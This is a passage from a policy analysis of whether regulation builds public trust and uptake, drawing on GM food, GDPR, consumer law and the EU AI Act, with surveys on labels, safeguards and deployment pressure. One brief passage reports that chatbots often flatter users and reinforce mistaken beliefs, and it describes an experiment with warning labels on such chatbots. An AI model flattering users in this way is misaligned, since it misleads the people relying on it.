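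The way Europe makes these decisions may have weakened any reassurance that approval provides. Governments have repeatedly failed to reach the required majority for or against a crop, leaving the European Commission to decide. Since 2015, they have also been able to ban the cultivation of crops that the EU's scientists consider safe, and more than half did so that year. A shopper who hears that experts consider a crop safe but her government bans growing it has little reason to feel reassured. She also has little chance to learn from experience, because supermarkets stock hardly any labelled GM food.

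The EU is now loosening its rules for some newer techniques. In 2018, its highest court ruled that gene-edited crops were covered by its GM rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Seeds of these plants will carry a label, but food made from them will not. Because shoppers will see no sign of the technique or the rule, sales of the food will be weak evidence of whether they accept gene editing.

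### Online data protection

Of the four cases, only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a strict new law with a clear starting date. It took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have it deleted, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

ITIF, which opposes strengthening privacy law beyond a basic level, has argued in several publications since the GDPR took effect that stricter rules do not build trust. ITIF (2018) found that Europeans' trust stayed flat between 2009 and 2017 although privacy rules became stricter, and that Europeans trusted the internet about as much as people in Nigeria and South Africa, where regulation was moderate. None of this evidence tests the GDPR's effect, because the trust survey behind ITIF's main report came out in the month the law took effect, and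 its figures on internet use end in 2017.

ITIF's later claim does concern the GDPR. A year after the law took effect, Castro and Chivot (2019) cited survey data showing European trust in the internet at its lowest in a decade and concluded that the GDPR had no impact on that trust. But other events could have lowered trust. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Trust might have fallen further without the GDPR, and comparing European trust over time cannot rule this out.

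Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, found signs of a gain in trust. *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation* (Howell, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey in 31 countries that asked whether people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. EU membership was associated with about 6 per cent more trust, after adjusting for how democratic each country was. More democratic countries otherwise tended to have less trust.

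Howell argues that rules should address real harms, "not merely assuage fears", and does not take this as a reason to regulate. In the full study, *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) suggests that the mere presence of regulation may change perceptions whether or not it makes anyone safer. Any extra trust gained this way would be unwarranted.

Her result is somewhat more persuasive because it does not obviously help her side of the policy debate, but it still compares countries at only one point in time. EU members share much besides the GDPR, including older privacy laws and close economic ties. The two think tanks also measured different things. Europeans could believe that companies will protect their data and still distrust the internet because of fraud, abuse or false news.

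Independent studies provide little evidence of a large gain in trust. Researchers in Germany surveyed the same people before and after the GDPR took effect, and also ran an experiment telling some of them about the law. Neither method showed that the law had raised trust in organisations that collect data. Many people may not have known enough about the GDPR to be reassured by it. Only about two-fifths of the answers to a question about it showed real understanding of its contents.

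However, knowing about the law is not always enough. In the Netherlands, awareness was high, but many people doubted that their new rights would work in practice. *GDPR* (2024), a study of workers who helped to implement the law, reviews research with similar findings. In one survey, people liked the GDPR but were sceptical about its enforcement. A three-year follow-up found no significant effect on their awareness or on their control over their data.

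Other research covered in *GDPR* suggests that cookie notices have made people feel both more in control of their data and more at risk. The attention and control routes described earlier would produce this result, and the two effects could cancel out in a survey of overall trust. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), also found mixed results. Around the time the law took effect, some surveys reported less concern about privacy or more willingness to share data, while others found that people distrusted the GDPR and the institutions behind it.

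Weekly visits per website fell by an estimated 5 per cent on average in the first three months and 10 per cent after 18 months. Consent requests make websites more tiresome to use, and limits on tracking make it harder for them to attract visitors through advertising, so the drop need not reflect fear.

People seem to care which country's law covers their data. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 1,734 Americans and Europeans whether they would use a fictional app that reads users' emails to improve their writing, and randomly varied where the app stored its data. Willingness was 11 percentage points higher when the servers were in the EU rather than Hong Kong, or 8 points higher after adjusting for people's preference for their own jurisdiction.

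Brandimarte and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger legal protection, but it could also reflect people's opinions of the governments. Someone may avoid storing emails in Hong Kong because they fear the Chinese state, without knowing anything about Hong Kong's privacy law. Comparing the EU with the United States reduces this problem, and the gap there was only about 4 points, small enough to be due to chance. Giving people more detail about the protection in each jurisdiction also did not change the results, though it should have if the law itself was reassuring them.

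### Does basic protection help where there was little before?

Under ITIF's argument, trust could rise when basic protection is first introduced, and an earlier European law supports that part of the argument. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states put into force between 2007 and 2010, banned misleading and aggressive selling throughout the EU. Because it set a minimum standard, it changed the most in countries where consumers had been poorly protected.

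Rösner, Haucap and Heimeshoff (2020) used this difference in *The Impact of Consumer Protection in the Digital Age*, a difference-in-differences study of about 180,000 survey responses from 28 countries. Legal experts had given Bulgaria, Malta and Portugal the lowest rating for consumer protection before the directive. The researchers compared the change in those three countries with that in the other 25.

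Respondents said how far they agreed that retailers and service providers respected their consumer rights. After the directive, the share who agreed or strongly agreed rose by about 11 percentage points more in the three weakly protected countries than elsewhere. Trust in public authorities to protect consumers also rose, by about 9 points. People in the three countries became more likely to buy online from other EU countries, but not from sellers in their own country. This fits the theory that shoppers had avoided foreign sellers because they did not know what protection they would get.

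The extra trust may have been warranted, because the directive could have improved retailers' behavior as well as making people feel safer. But the result depends on three countries, and other events in any of them could have influenced it. Portugal may not belong in the group, since a second panel of experts gave it a middling rating. Even so, Rösner and colleagues provide the clearest evidence among these cases that a rule raised both trust and use, and it did so where people had been least protected.

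### Why comparisons between countries mislead

European GM crops show that strict approval does not guarantee acceptance, and aviation shows that strict rules do not necessarily scare people away. But we cannot tell from four industries how much a typical rule raises or lowers trust, because the industries also differ in how many deaths they have caused, how much people need them and how easily people can avoid them.

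Comparing many countries provides more cases but brings back the problem of reverse causation. Aghion and colleagues found that countries where people distrust one another tend to regulate business more heavily. Among individuals in former communist countries, those who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy could be preferable to a market one, after adjustment for income, education and other differences. Those who distrusted the government were also 3 points more likely to say so, apparently because they trusted private business even less than the officials who would control it.

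A heavily regulated industry could therefore be distrusted even if its rules reassured people. Suppose that voters who fear an industry impose strict rules on it, and the rules remove a third of their fear. They may still be more afraid than people in a country where voters never saw a need for such rules. Someone who compared only the levels of fear in the two countries could wrongly conclude that regulation had caused the difference.

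Aghion and colleagues looked for an effect in the other direction by studying countries where communist governments fell and state control shrank. Between about 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than in the established market economies of the OECD. Distrust of companies rose by about 8 points more, but chance could explain that difference. The end of communism also brought deep recessions and upheaval in almost every part of life, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen if a stable country relaxed a safety rule.

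How fairly officials enforce rules may matter more for trust than how many rules there are. Leibrecht and Pitlik (2018), in *Is Trust in Companies Rooted in Social Trust, or Regulatory Quality*, combined surveys from about 60 democracies between 1995 and 2014 with two indices from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets. One index rates the impartiality of courts and the protection of property and contracts. The other rates how far the state restricts lending, hiring and business. People had more confidence in major companies where the legal system was more impartial, and less where the state imposed more restrictions.

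Leibrecht and Pitlik suggest that people may take heavy regulation as a signal that "something is going wrong" in business. Their data cannot distinguish this danger-signal effect from the reverse explanation, that voters who lose confidence in companies demand more restrictions. The study adjusts for lasting differences between countries, but confidence and regulation can still change together within a country after a banking crisis. The result for restrictions came from lending and general business rules, not labour law, and neither index measures product safety.

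The researchers had also expected impartial enforcement to matter most to people who distrust strangers, because those people have more need of a fair enforcer. Their main test did not support this. Impartial enforcement was at least as closely linked to confidence in companies among people who trusted others. A second test, which measured confidence in companies relative to confidence in courts, gave the idea some support, as the link with impartiality was slightly stronger among people who distrusted strangers.

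## Does regulating AI make people trust it or use it more?

Airliners and nuclear reactors have had strict rules for decades, but laws written specifically for AI are only a few years old, so the public has had little time to see whether they work. Most of the evidence on how they affect trust and use comes from opinion polls, experiments in which people read about a safeguard, and surveys of how many people use AI.

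### What people say laws would do

Greenberg reports in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* that 72 per cent of UK residents say laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey round in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

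Britain passed no general AI law between the two rounds, so the increase cannot come from experience of one. Over the same period, people became more concerned about all six uses of AI that both rounds covered. A law could relieve more discomfort in people who are more worried, so some of the increase may reflect sincere predictions that a law would help. But response substitution would produce the same increase if people who had grown uneasy about AI used the question to express that unease.

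Other answers also suggest that people were endorsing protection in general. Sixty-five per cent said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable, and 61 per cent said the same about more information on how AI had contributed to a decision. Fairly similar shares of people welcomed a law, an appeal and an explanation, even though these would do very different things for someone refused a loan.

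The KPMG and University of Melbourne study of 47 countries found that 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation. Such broad demand for regulation is a poor guide to trust, as a German poll illustrates. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from Germany's digital industry association, reports that 92 per cent of Germans wanted an off switch for every AI system and almost half feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Yet a majority saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, and most of that majority must have wanted the switch too, since only 8 per cent of Germans did not ask for it.

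Pollsters could estimate a law's effect more accurately by using the question format that Graham and Coppock recommend and naming the law and the body that enforces it. People who welcome "laws and regulation" in a questionnaire are probably imagining rules that work, but a real law is enforced by a government they may not trust.

### Do people trust governments to regulate AI?

*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. A median of 55 per cent of people had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32 per cent did not. Trust ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India.

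Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, gives a similar average of 54 per cent but puts the United States last, at 31 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in Pew's survey. The gap probably reflects the questions. The AI Index figure comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asked about trust in the *government* to regulate AI *responsibly*. Pew asked about trust in the *country* to regulate it *effectively*, and counted people who had only "some" trust. Americans who dislike the current administration might say they don't trust the government but still have some trust in the country, which also has courts, state legislatures and career officials. The last place also depends on which countries were surveyed, because Ipsos did not include Greece.

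An even larger gap appears in Germany. Pew found that about two-thirds or more of Germans trusted their country to regulate AI. But an earlier poll by the German company Forsa, described in The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, found that 45 per cent had little confidence in official efforts to control AI risks and 23 per cent had none. Forsa had asked how much people trusted German and European policies to "limit potential negative effects of AI technologies". That wording mentions harm and requires people to predict success, which is a harder test than Pew's. Because the choice of question can make the same public look trusting or distrustful, a government that wants to know whether a new law has raised trust has to ask the same question before and after.

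Trust in regulators also goes with enthusiasm for the technology. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the difference was 35 percentage points. Confidence in regulators might make people excited, or excitement might make them think well of everyone involved, as Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded about GM food. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country to regulate AI more than other people did. This partly supports the second explanation, because party loyalty is usually older than any AI policy and so can't be a result of it. An election could also change trust in AI regulation even if the rules stayed the same.

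The AI Index reports that a median of 53 per cent of people in Pew's survey trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The EU also has the most comprehensive AI law of the three, but the law may not explain its higher rating. Few people are likely to know what the law contains, and they may be expressing their general opinion of the three governments.

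### A law that few people have heard of

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, describe three main tiers:

- systems that pose an unacceptable risk, which the Act bans, such as software that infers students' emotions in class or predicts from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime;
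- high-risk systems, which must meet compulsory requirements, such as software that grades exams or decides who gets a promotion;
- minimal-risk systems, for which the requirements are voluntary, such as software that summarises books or helps programmers write code.

Some systems must also tell people they are dealing with AI, and many summaries count these systems as a fourth tier, "limited risk". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

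Ordinary people can notice very little of this. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic records, and make human oversight possible. A job applicant assessed by such a system would see none of this. Companies also judge for themselves whether a system in one of the listed areas poses a significant risk, so the applicant may not see an official decision either.

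Most Germans and Austrians surveyed had never heard of the Act. The Decoder reports that this was true of 72 per cent of the 1,001 Germans in the Forsa poll. In Austria, Marketagent's *Zwischen Zauberstab und Datenfresser* (2025), a survey of 1,000 people aged 14 to 75, put the figure at 71 per cent and found that 79 per cent wanted AI regulated by law. At least half of the Austrian respondents therefore wanted such regulation but had never heard of the Act.

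Low awareness limits how much the Act can directly reassure or alarm people. Suppose it raised trust in AI by 10 percentage points among people who had heard of it. If only 28 per cent had heard of it, trust in the whole population would rise by 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 points. The margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,000 people is over 4 points, so pollsters would probably miss the effect.

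The TÜV Association, which represents German testing and certification companies, drew a different lesson from the Forsa poll, arguing that people's doubts about official control of AI showed the need to implement the Act quickly. Its members might gain work from compulsory testing. Implementing a law that people don't know about will not reassure them unless it makes AI visibly safer or gives them something else they notice.

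The Act could still affect trust indirectly. Heart patients benefited from stent trials they had never heard of because their doctors followed the results. Hospitals, schools and journalists could play a similar role for AI if they receive the Act's documents and can judge them. It will take years of use to tell whether this happens.

### How people judge AI when nobody tells them the tier

Lima and colleagues asked whether people's views of AI risks already roughly match the Act's classification. They analysed 1,413 responses from people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant read one-line descriptions of four AI systems, drawn at random from a list of 48 that covered all three tiers. Participants rated how much risk each system posed to 13 rights and values, including health, personal data and democracy, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). They then said whether each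 system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

The descriptions did not state each system's legal tier. The researchers expected that if people judged risk as the Act does, they would rate banned systems at about 6, high-risk ones at 3 to 5 and minimal-risk ones at 0 to 2. Instead, people rated all 48 systems as moderately risky. Average ratings across all systems ranged from 2.57 for risk to the environment to 3.76 for risk to personal data. The next table gives the estimated difference from minimal-risk systems for six of the 13 items.

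| Perceived risk to | High-risk systems | Banned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | +0.40 | +0.67 |
| Equal treatment | +0.45 | +0.65 |
| Rule of law | +0.40 | +0.58 |
| Safety | +0.37 | +0.47 |
| Personal data | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.35 |
| Intellectual property | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.13 (not significant) |

People ranked the tiers in roughly the legal order, but even the largest gap was about a ninth of the distance from "no risk" to "extreme risk". For most of the 13 items, they did not reliably distinguish banned from high-risk systems.

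The similar ratings may partly reflect uncertainty. A person who knows nothing about software that estimates the risk of crime may choose the middle of the scale, which the questionnaire labelled "moderate risk". Lima and colleagues also point out that each short description could cover several products, and that people may have erred on the side of caution. More detailed descriptions of who would use a system, and for what, might have produced larger differences.

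Opinions about rules were similarly uniform. Most people wanted some regulation of every system, including the book summariser, but few wanted bans. Only about one in four chose a ban even for the banned systems that people most wanted to prohibit. A 2020 European Commission consultation had hinted at this preference, with 55 per cent of business respondents and 39 per cent of citizens agreeing that compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI. However, only 406 citizens replied, and people who answer official consultations are unlikely to be typical.

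These results show what people would learn from seeing the tiers. By the danger-signal argument, a student who saw an exam grader labeled "high-risk" would learn that officials consider it more dangerous than she had thought. She would also learn that it has to meet safety requirements. A "minimal risk" label on a chatbot could reassure her, or she could worry when she learned that most of the requirements are voluntary. The study did not test either reaction.

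The tiers could also make trust more accurate. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to use systems the Act treats as harmless and fairly open to using ones it bans. If the Act's risk ratings are correct, publicising the tiers should raise trust in the harmless systems and lower it in the banned ones, even if average trust in AI does not change.

### Do the Act's safeguards lower perceived risk?

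Hanna Kröll and colleagues studied this question in a representative sample of Austrians and published *AI risk perceptions and the effect of AI Act Safeguards* in August 2026. The University of Graz's *Gewinn und Gefahr* reports that the public's judgments of risk sometimes differed markedly from those in the law.

The Act gives people much more protection against a system the Austrians welcomed than against one that worried many of them. EU law imposes strict safeguards on software that detects tiredness in lorry drivers, because it processes sensitive data about their bodies and intervenes in how they drive. The Austrians cared more about road safety, and Stefan Thalmann, one of the researchers, says they saw the legal requirement as excessive. Many felt uneasy about customer-service chatbots, which the Act places in a low tier, because they feared manipulation, false information or misuse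 of their data.

According to the University of Graz, even additional protective measures hardly persuaded people who saw AI as particularly risky. This goes against the earlier theory of inference from rules, which predicts that worried people would be the easiest to reassure.

One possible explanation is doubt about enforcement. Suppose a worried person thinks a safeguard would remove 60 per cent of the harm if companies obeyed it, but sees only a one-in-five chance that they will. She then expects it to remove 12 per cent of the harm, just under the 13 per cent needed to reassure a worried person in the earlier illustration. Someone with the same fear but less doubt that companies will obey would be reassured.

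The safeguards may also address the wrong fear. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the harm from AI that Austrians most often reported experiencing or observing was a loss of human interaction and connection (56 per cent), which better records and more accurate data would not restore.

A third explanation follows from Poortinga and Pidgeon's account of GM food. People who dislike AI may rate it as very risky to express that dislike, whatever protections a questionnaire describes. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking people which harms they fear and whether they expect companies to obey the rules. If doubt about enforcement is the cause, describing a strict inspector should lower perceived risk more than describing another duty for companies.

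Whatever the cause, the pattern resembles how weakly unvaccinated Americans responded to full approval of the Pfizer vaccine. A government that promotes AI safeguards will probably win over few of AI's strongest critics. It may do better with people who are unsure, though a survey cannot show whether they would remember the safeguards a month later.

### When "safeguards" beat "no safeguards"

Another experiment found a large effect, but on a different kind of acceptance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public about a possible future AI system with experiences of its own, such as pain, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group learned that there were safeguards and norms to make the system less likely to suffer, another learned that there were none, and a control group received no further information. Everyone then gave their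 view on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

Average support was about one point higher with safeguards than without. Among the AI researchers, 56 per cent were supportive when they read that there were safeguards, compared with 22 per cent when they read that there were none. Effects this large are rare in research on regulation. In the six-country experiment, for example, fines raised trust in regulators far less.

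Announcing AI safeguards might reassure the public much less than the size of this effect suggests. The safeguards in this experiment protected the AI system, not its users, so people were making a moral judgment about the treatment of another being. The effect also compares people who were told about safeguards with people who were explicitly told there were none. Hearing that nobody has taken any precautions may alarm people, and that alarm contributes to the gap just as much as any reassurance does. When a government announces a new law, most people have heard nothing either way, so the control group is the better benchmark.

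The same caution applies to political arguments about AI. A campaigner who tells the public that AI is unregulated may increase both support for a law and the relief people feel when it passes. Someone comparing polls from just before and just after it passed would then credit the law with removing a fear that the campaign had created.

### Seals, disclosures and warnings

A seal of approval is a visible safeguard. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that certification labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, particularly when more was at stake. A 2024 study by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference to trust, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Maman and colleagues found a similar pattern with company pledges. In both cases, people who trust institutions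 may simply be more trusting in general.

The Act's most visible requirement is disclosure rather than certification. Since 2 August 2026, companies and public bodies have had to tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems and to disclose some kinds of AI-generated content. Ipsos found in 2025 that 79 per cent of people across 30 countries thought products using AI should have to disclose it. In *Pröll* (2026), a press release from the Austrian chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt), the politician Alexander Pröll says labelling creates trust by making AI visible. The Austrian government is using a uniform label across its administration, starting with the chatbot "ida".

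Thirteen experiments published in 2025 by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann give reason to doubt that claim. Participants judged professors, analysts, managers and investment funds, among others, and trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

This loss of trust differs from the danger-signal effect because people don't have to infer anything about why officials required the disclosure. They learn that someone relied on AI and hold it against that person. GM labels can work the same way. A disclosure rule may therefore lower trust in a professor who used AI to grade essays without changing anyone's view of AI itself.

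The Austrian chatbot is probably an easier case. Most people who open a chat window on a government website already suspect that software is answering, so they learn little from the label. Hidden uses are harder, since people might not suspect that AI helped write an official letter until they see the label. But an office that conceals its use of AI risks a greater loss of trust if someone finds out. Trust that depends on concealment is also unwarranted, at least to the extent that people would have judged the letter differently if they had known.

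Warnings go further than disclosures by telling people what could go wrong. Chatbots often flatter their users, which can strengthen mistaken beliefs. In an experiment reported in June 2026, warning labels on flattering chatbots slightly lowered trust but barely changed how much the chatbots influenced people. If trust were the only measure, a regulator might wrongly conclude that the labels had made users appropriately careful, and someone who wanted wider adoption might complain that the labels had scared them.

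Trust scales can also miss a good outcome. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied real-time warnings to chatbot users about problems such as false certainty and invented information. Users could answer, among other options, that they trusted AI responses significantly less, or that they were more cautious but still found the responses useful. The second answer is close to what a good warning should achieve, but a single question about overall trust would record both as a decline. Response substitution may still distort these answers, because the questionnaire asks people how their own perception has changed.

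### Why has use grown without much trust?

People have taken up AI quickly despite limited trust and regulation. In the Melbourne study, 58 per cent of employees used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, according to Stanford HAI, and 53 per cent said they trusted it for work. In Britain, 40 per cent of people in the Ada Lovelace survey had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, even though concern about AI had risen since the earlier round on every measure that was repeated.

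People can accept AI without trusting it. In Austria, 66 per cent accepted or approved of AI, but 40 per cent were willing to trust it. Seventy-five per cent were concerned about negative outcomes and 41 per cent had experienced or observed some, while 63 per cent had experienced or observed benefits. People seem to weigh the benefits against their fears, so a rule could reduce their fear without changing their decision if they were already persuaded by the benefits.

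Much everyday use of AI requires little trust because people can check the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can read the new version before sending it. A safety law adds little to her confidence because the risk is small and she can see most of it. The Melbourne study found that employees do not always check, but being able to check may be enough for people to start using AI.

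Across countries, AI use and trust go together, which seems at first to contradict this account. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80 per cent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40 to 48 per cent trusted it. But trust may follow from use as well as encourage it. The survey was also online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population, so some of the pattern reflects who answered.

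Regulation does not obviously explain the differences. North America and most of Europe fell in the same range, although the EU had passed a comprehensive AI law and the United States had not. The survey ran in late 2024 and early 2025, before most of the law applied, so it is weak evidence about the law's eventual effect. It does suggest that passing the law did not by itself raise trust much.

Changes in opinion over time don't show that the Act made people more positive about AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, but by only 5 in Britain, which was outside the EU and had no similar law. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would credit the Act with a gain of 5 to 7 points. However, the AI Index singled out these countries partly because optimism had grown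 there, and it also grew by 9 points in China. Most Germans had not heard of the Act even in late 2024, but they had had two years to try ChatGPT, which could also explain their growing optimism.

In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2025, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 to 59 per cent. The countries surveyed changed somewhat between rounds, but the two trends again suggest that people can grow more worried about AI and more convinced of its value at the same time.

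Even so, AI use might have grown faster with better legal protection, especially among people who still avoid it. The experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and it found no reliable difference between storing an app's data in the EU and in the United States. The app read users' private emails, which posed a risk they could not easily check. If legal protection made little difference for that app, it probably matters less for a chatbot that rewrites a paragraph.

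Protection may matter more where people cannot choose whether AI is used on them. A benefits claimant does not choose the software that assesses her, and she cannot switch to a rival. Her distrust will not appear in figures on use, though it may appear in appeals, complaints and votes. Only 18 per cent of people in the Ada Lovelace survey knew that AI could help assess claims for welfare benefits, compared with 90 per cent who had heard of facial recognition in policing. In the same survey, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That power may be a claimant's only protection, because the agency decides whether to use the software.

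## Does safety oversight raise or lower the pressure to deploy AI?

Deployment pressure is the commercial and political push to release AI systems and widen their use. Developers need revenue to train their next models, and ministers want the economic growth they expect AI to bring. A regulator's power to stop an unsafe AI product protects people such as benefits claimants only if officials will use it despite this pressure.

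A compulsory review may delay a release without changing the pressure to deploy, since the developer and its customers can stay as eager as before. The review may also change that pressure by affecting demand. Demand grows if the review reassures customers, which gives the developer more to gain from releasing the system, and falls if the review alarms them.

### When would a developer welcome a review?

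A delay costs the developer sales, but reassured customers may buy more later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model sells steadily for 180 days until a newer one replaces it. A review takes *d* days off that period and raises daily sales by a fraction *g* afterwards. The developer comes out ahead only if

(180 − *d*) × (1 + *g*) > 180, or *g* > *d*/(180 − *d*).

To make up for sales lost during the delay, a 14-day review would have to raise daily sales by about 8 per cent, a 30-day review by 20 per cent and a 90-day review by 100 per cent. American officials and companies considered all three periods in 2026.

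Grennan and Town's model implies that 12 more months of trials raised the use of heart stents by about 16 per cent. If AI customers responded as strongly to a review, the developer would gain from one that delayed release by 14 days and lose from one that delayed it by 30. They would probably respond less, since a few weeks of testing produce less evidence than a year of it. But a good result might also reassure customers about the developer's later models, and a review adds little delay if it runs alongside the developer's own tests.

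Reassurance is therefore most likely to add to deployment pressure when reviews are short. Developers whose products quickly go out of date have a financial reason to resist longer reviews, even ones that would win public trust.

### Danger as an advertisement

Unlike a stent, which is dangerous if it breaks, an AI system can be dangerous because of the same ability that customers want. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, traces the American government's interest in reviewing new models to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. Those abilities also made it a hacking risk. An attacker could use such a model to find weaknesses in software, but the software's owner could use it to find and repair them first.

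When officials restrict an AI model because of a dangerous capability, customers may conclude that it is dangerous, which lowers demand, but also that it is very good, which raises demand. The restriction could also push rival developers to match the model. These pressures to deploy should be weaker when the danger comes from a flaw no customer wants, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent facts.

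People have long suspected companies of exploiting this effect. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November. The GPT-2 and Mythos cases don't show how much a warning adds to demand, because each company was also announcing what its model could do.

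### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they feel protected. If this tendency were strong, oversight could both speed up AI deployment and make each use more dangerous, because users would check less of the system's output.

The best-known evidence concerns cars. In 1975, Peltzman, the economist who had criticised the 1962 drug law, argued that American safety standards had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers of safer cars took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Later studies have mostly found that riskier behaviour offsets less of the safety benefit than he claimed. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported that American seat-belt laws had saved lives, and found no significant evidence that belt wearers drove less carefully. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets also found little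 evidence that helmets make cyclists reckless.

AI users may compensate more than drivers do, since checking an answer is tedious and mistakes can be hard to spot. The Melbourne survey found that most employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking it, but the survey did not compare people who thought a regulator had tested the system with people who did not. Researchers could tell a random half of users that a regulator had approved a chatbot, then count how many planted errors each half noticed. But people can only respond to protection they know about, and most Germans had never heard of the AI Act.

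Wider use can increase total harm even if nobody becomes careless. If a rule cuts the harm from each use by a fraction *r* and raises use by a fraction *g*, total harm becomes (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*) times its former level. If use rose by 16 per cent, as in the stent example, the rule would have to make each use about 14 per cent safer to keep total harm constant. The rule could still be worthwhile if total harm rose, because extra use also brings extra benefits. But a government that measures only the growth in use would not know that total harm had risen.

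### Trust for the sake of uptake

Governments often want the public to trust AI so that more people will use it. The purposes listed in Article 1 of the EU's AI Act include promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

Britain has made the connection more directly. Its 2023 White Paper on AI regulation aimed for growth, public trust and global leadership, and argued that people who do not trust AI will be reluctant to use it. In January 2025, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended that regulators report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. Such reports would encourage regulators to count wider use as a success. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, regulators cut corners when their funding depends on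 adoption. The British recommendation does not tie funding to adoption, but it would give regulators a similar incentive.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2022), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that the AI Act will succeed in engineering citizens' trust. They object that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The strength of this objection depends on who decides what is acceptable. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that the proposed law left risk assessment largely to AI developers. A company that sells hiring software would therefore judge how much risk to job applicants was acceptable. Applicants could reasonably distrust the software even if the company had complied with the law. If they trusted it because of that compliance, they might trust it more than it deserved.

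Defenders of the Act can reply that it sets no explicit target for human trust, and so succeeds if it makes AI safer, whatever people feel about it. This answers the objection that a law cannot create trust, but defenders who take this position can no longer argue that the Act will increase AI uptake by making people more trusting.

They can also reply that every safety regulator has to accept some risk. Medicines agencies approve drugs with side effects, and a law that demanded perfect safety would keep almost everything off the market. Critics of the draft Act thought that even its duty to reduce risks as far as possible was unworkable, and the European Parliament proposed adding a reasonableness standard. This is a good argument for accepting some risk, but not for letting the developer judge how much, which the FDA does not let drug companies do.

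Laux and colleagues would give the public a larger role in these judgments. Evidence that this would build trust is mixed. A regulator's inclusiveness raised trust in Maman's experiment, but news of residents' involvement lowered it in Innsbruck.

### How managers respond to news of regulation

Most people meet AI through an organisation that has decided to use it, so deployment also depends on managers. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues showed randomly chosen proposals for AI regulation to more than a thousand American managers. Those who received information about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on buying AI software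 or training employees to use it.

The experiment therefore suggests that news of regulation reduces deployment pressure among business customers, but it does not establish why. Managers may have learned from the proposals about dangers they had overlooked, which would be a danger-signal or attention effect. They may also have expected compliance to be expensive and postponed buying software until they knew what the law would require. The planned spending on strategy fits both explanations.

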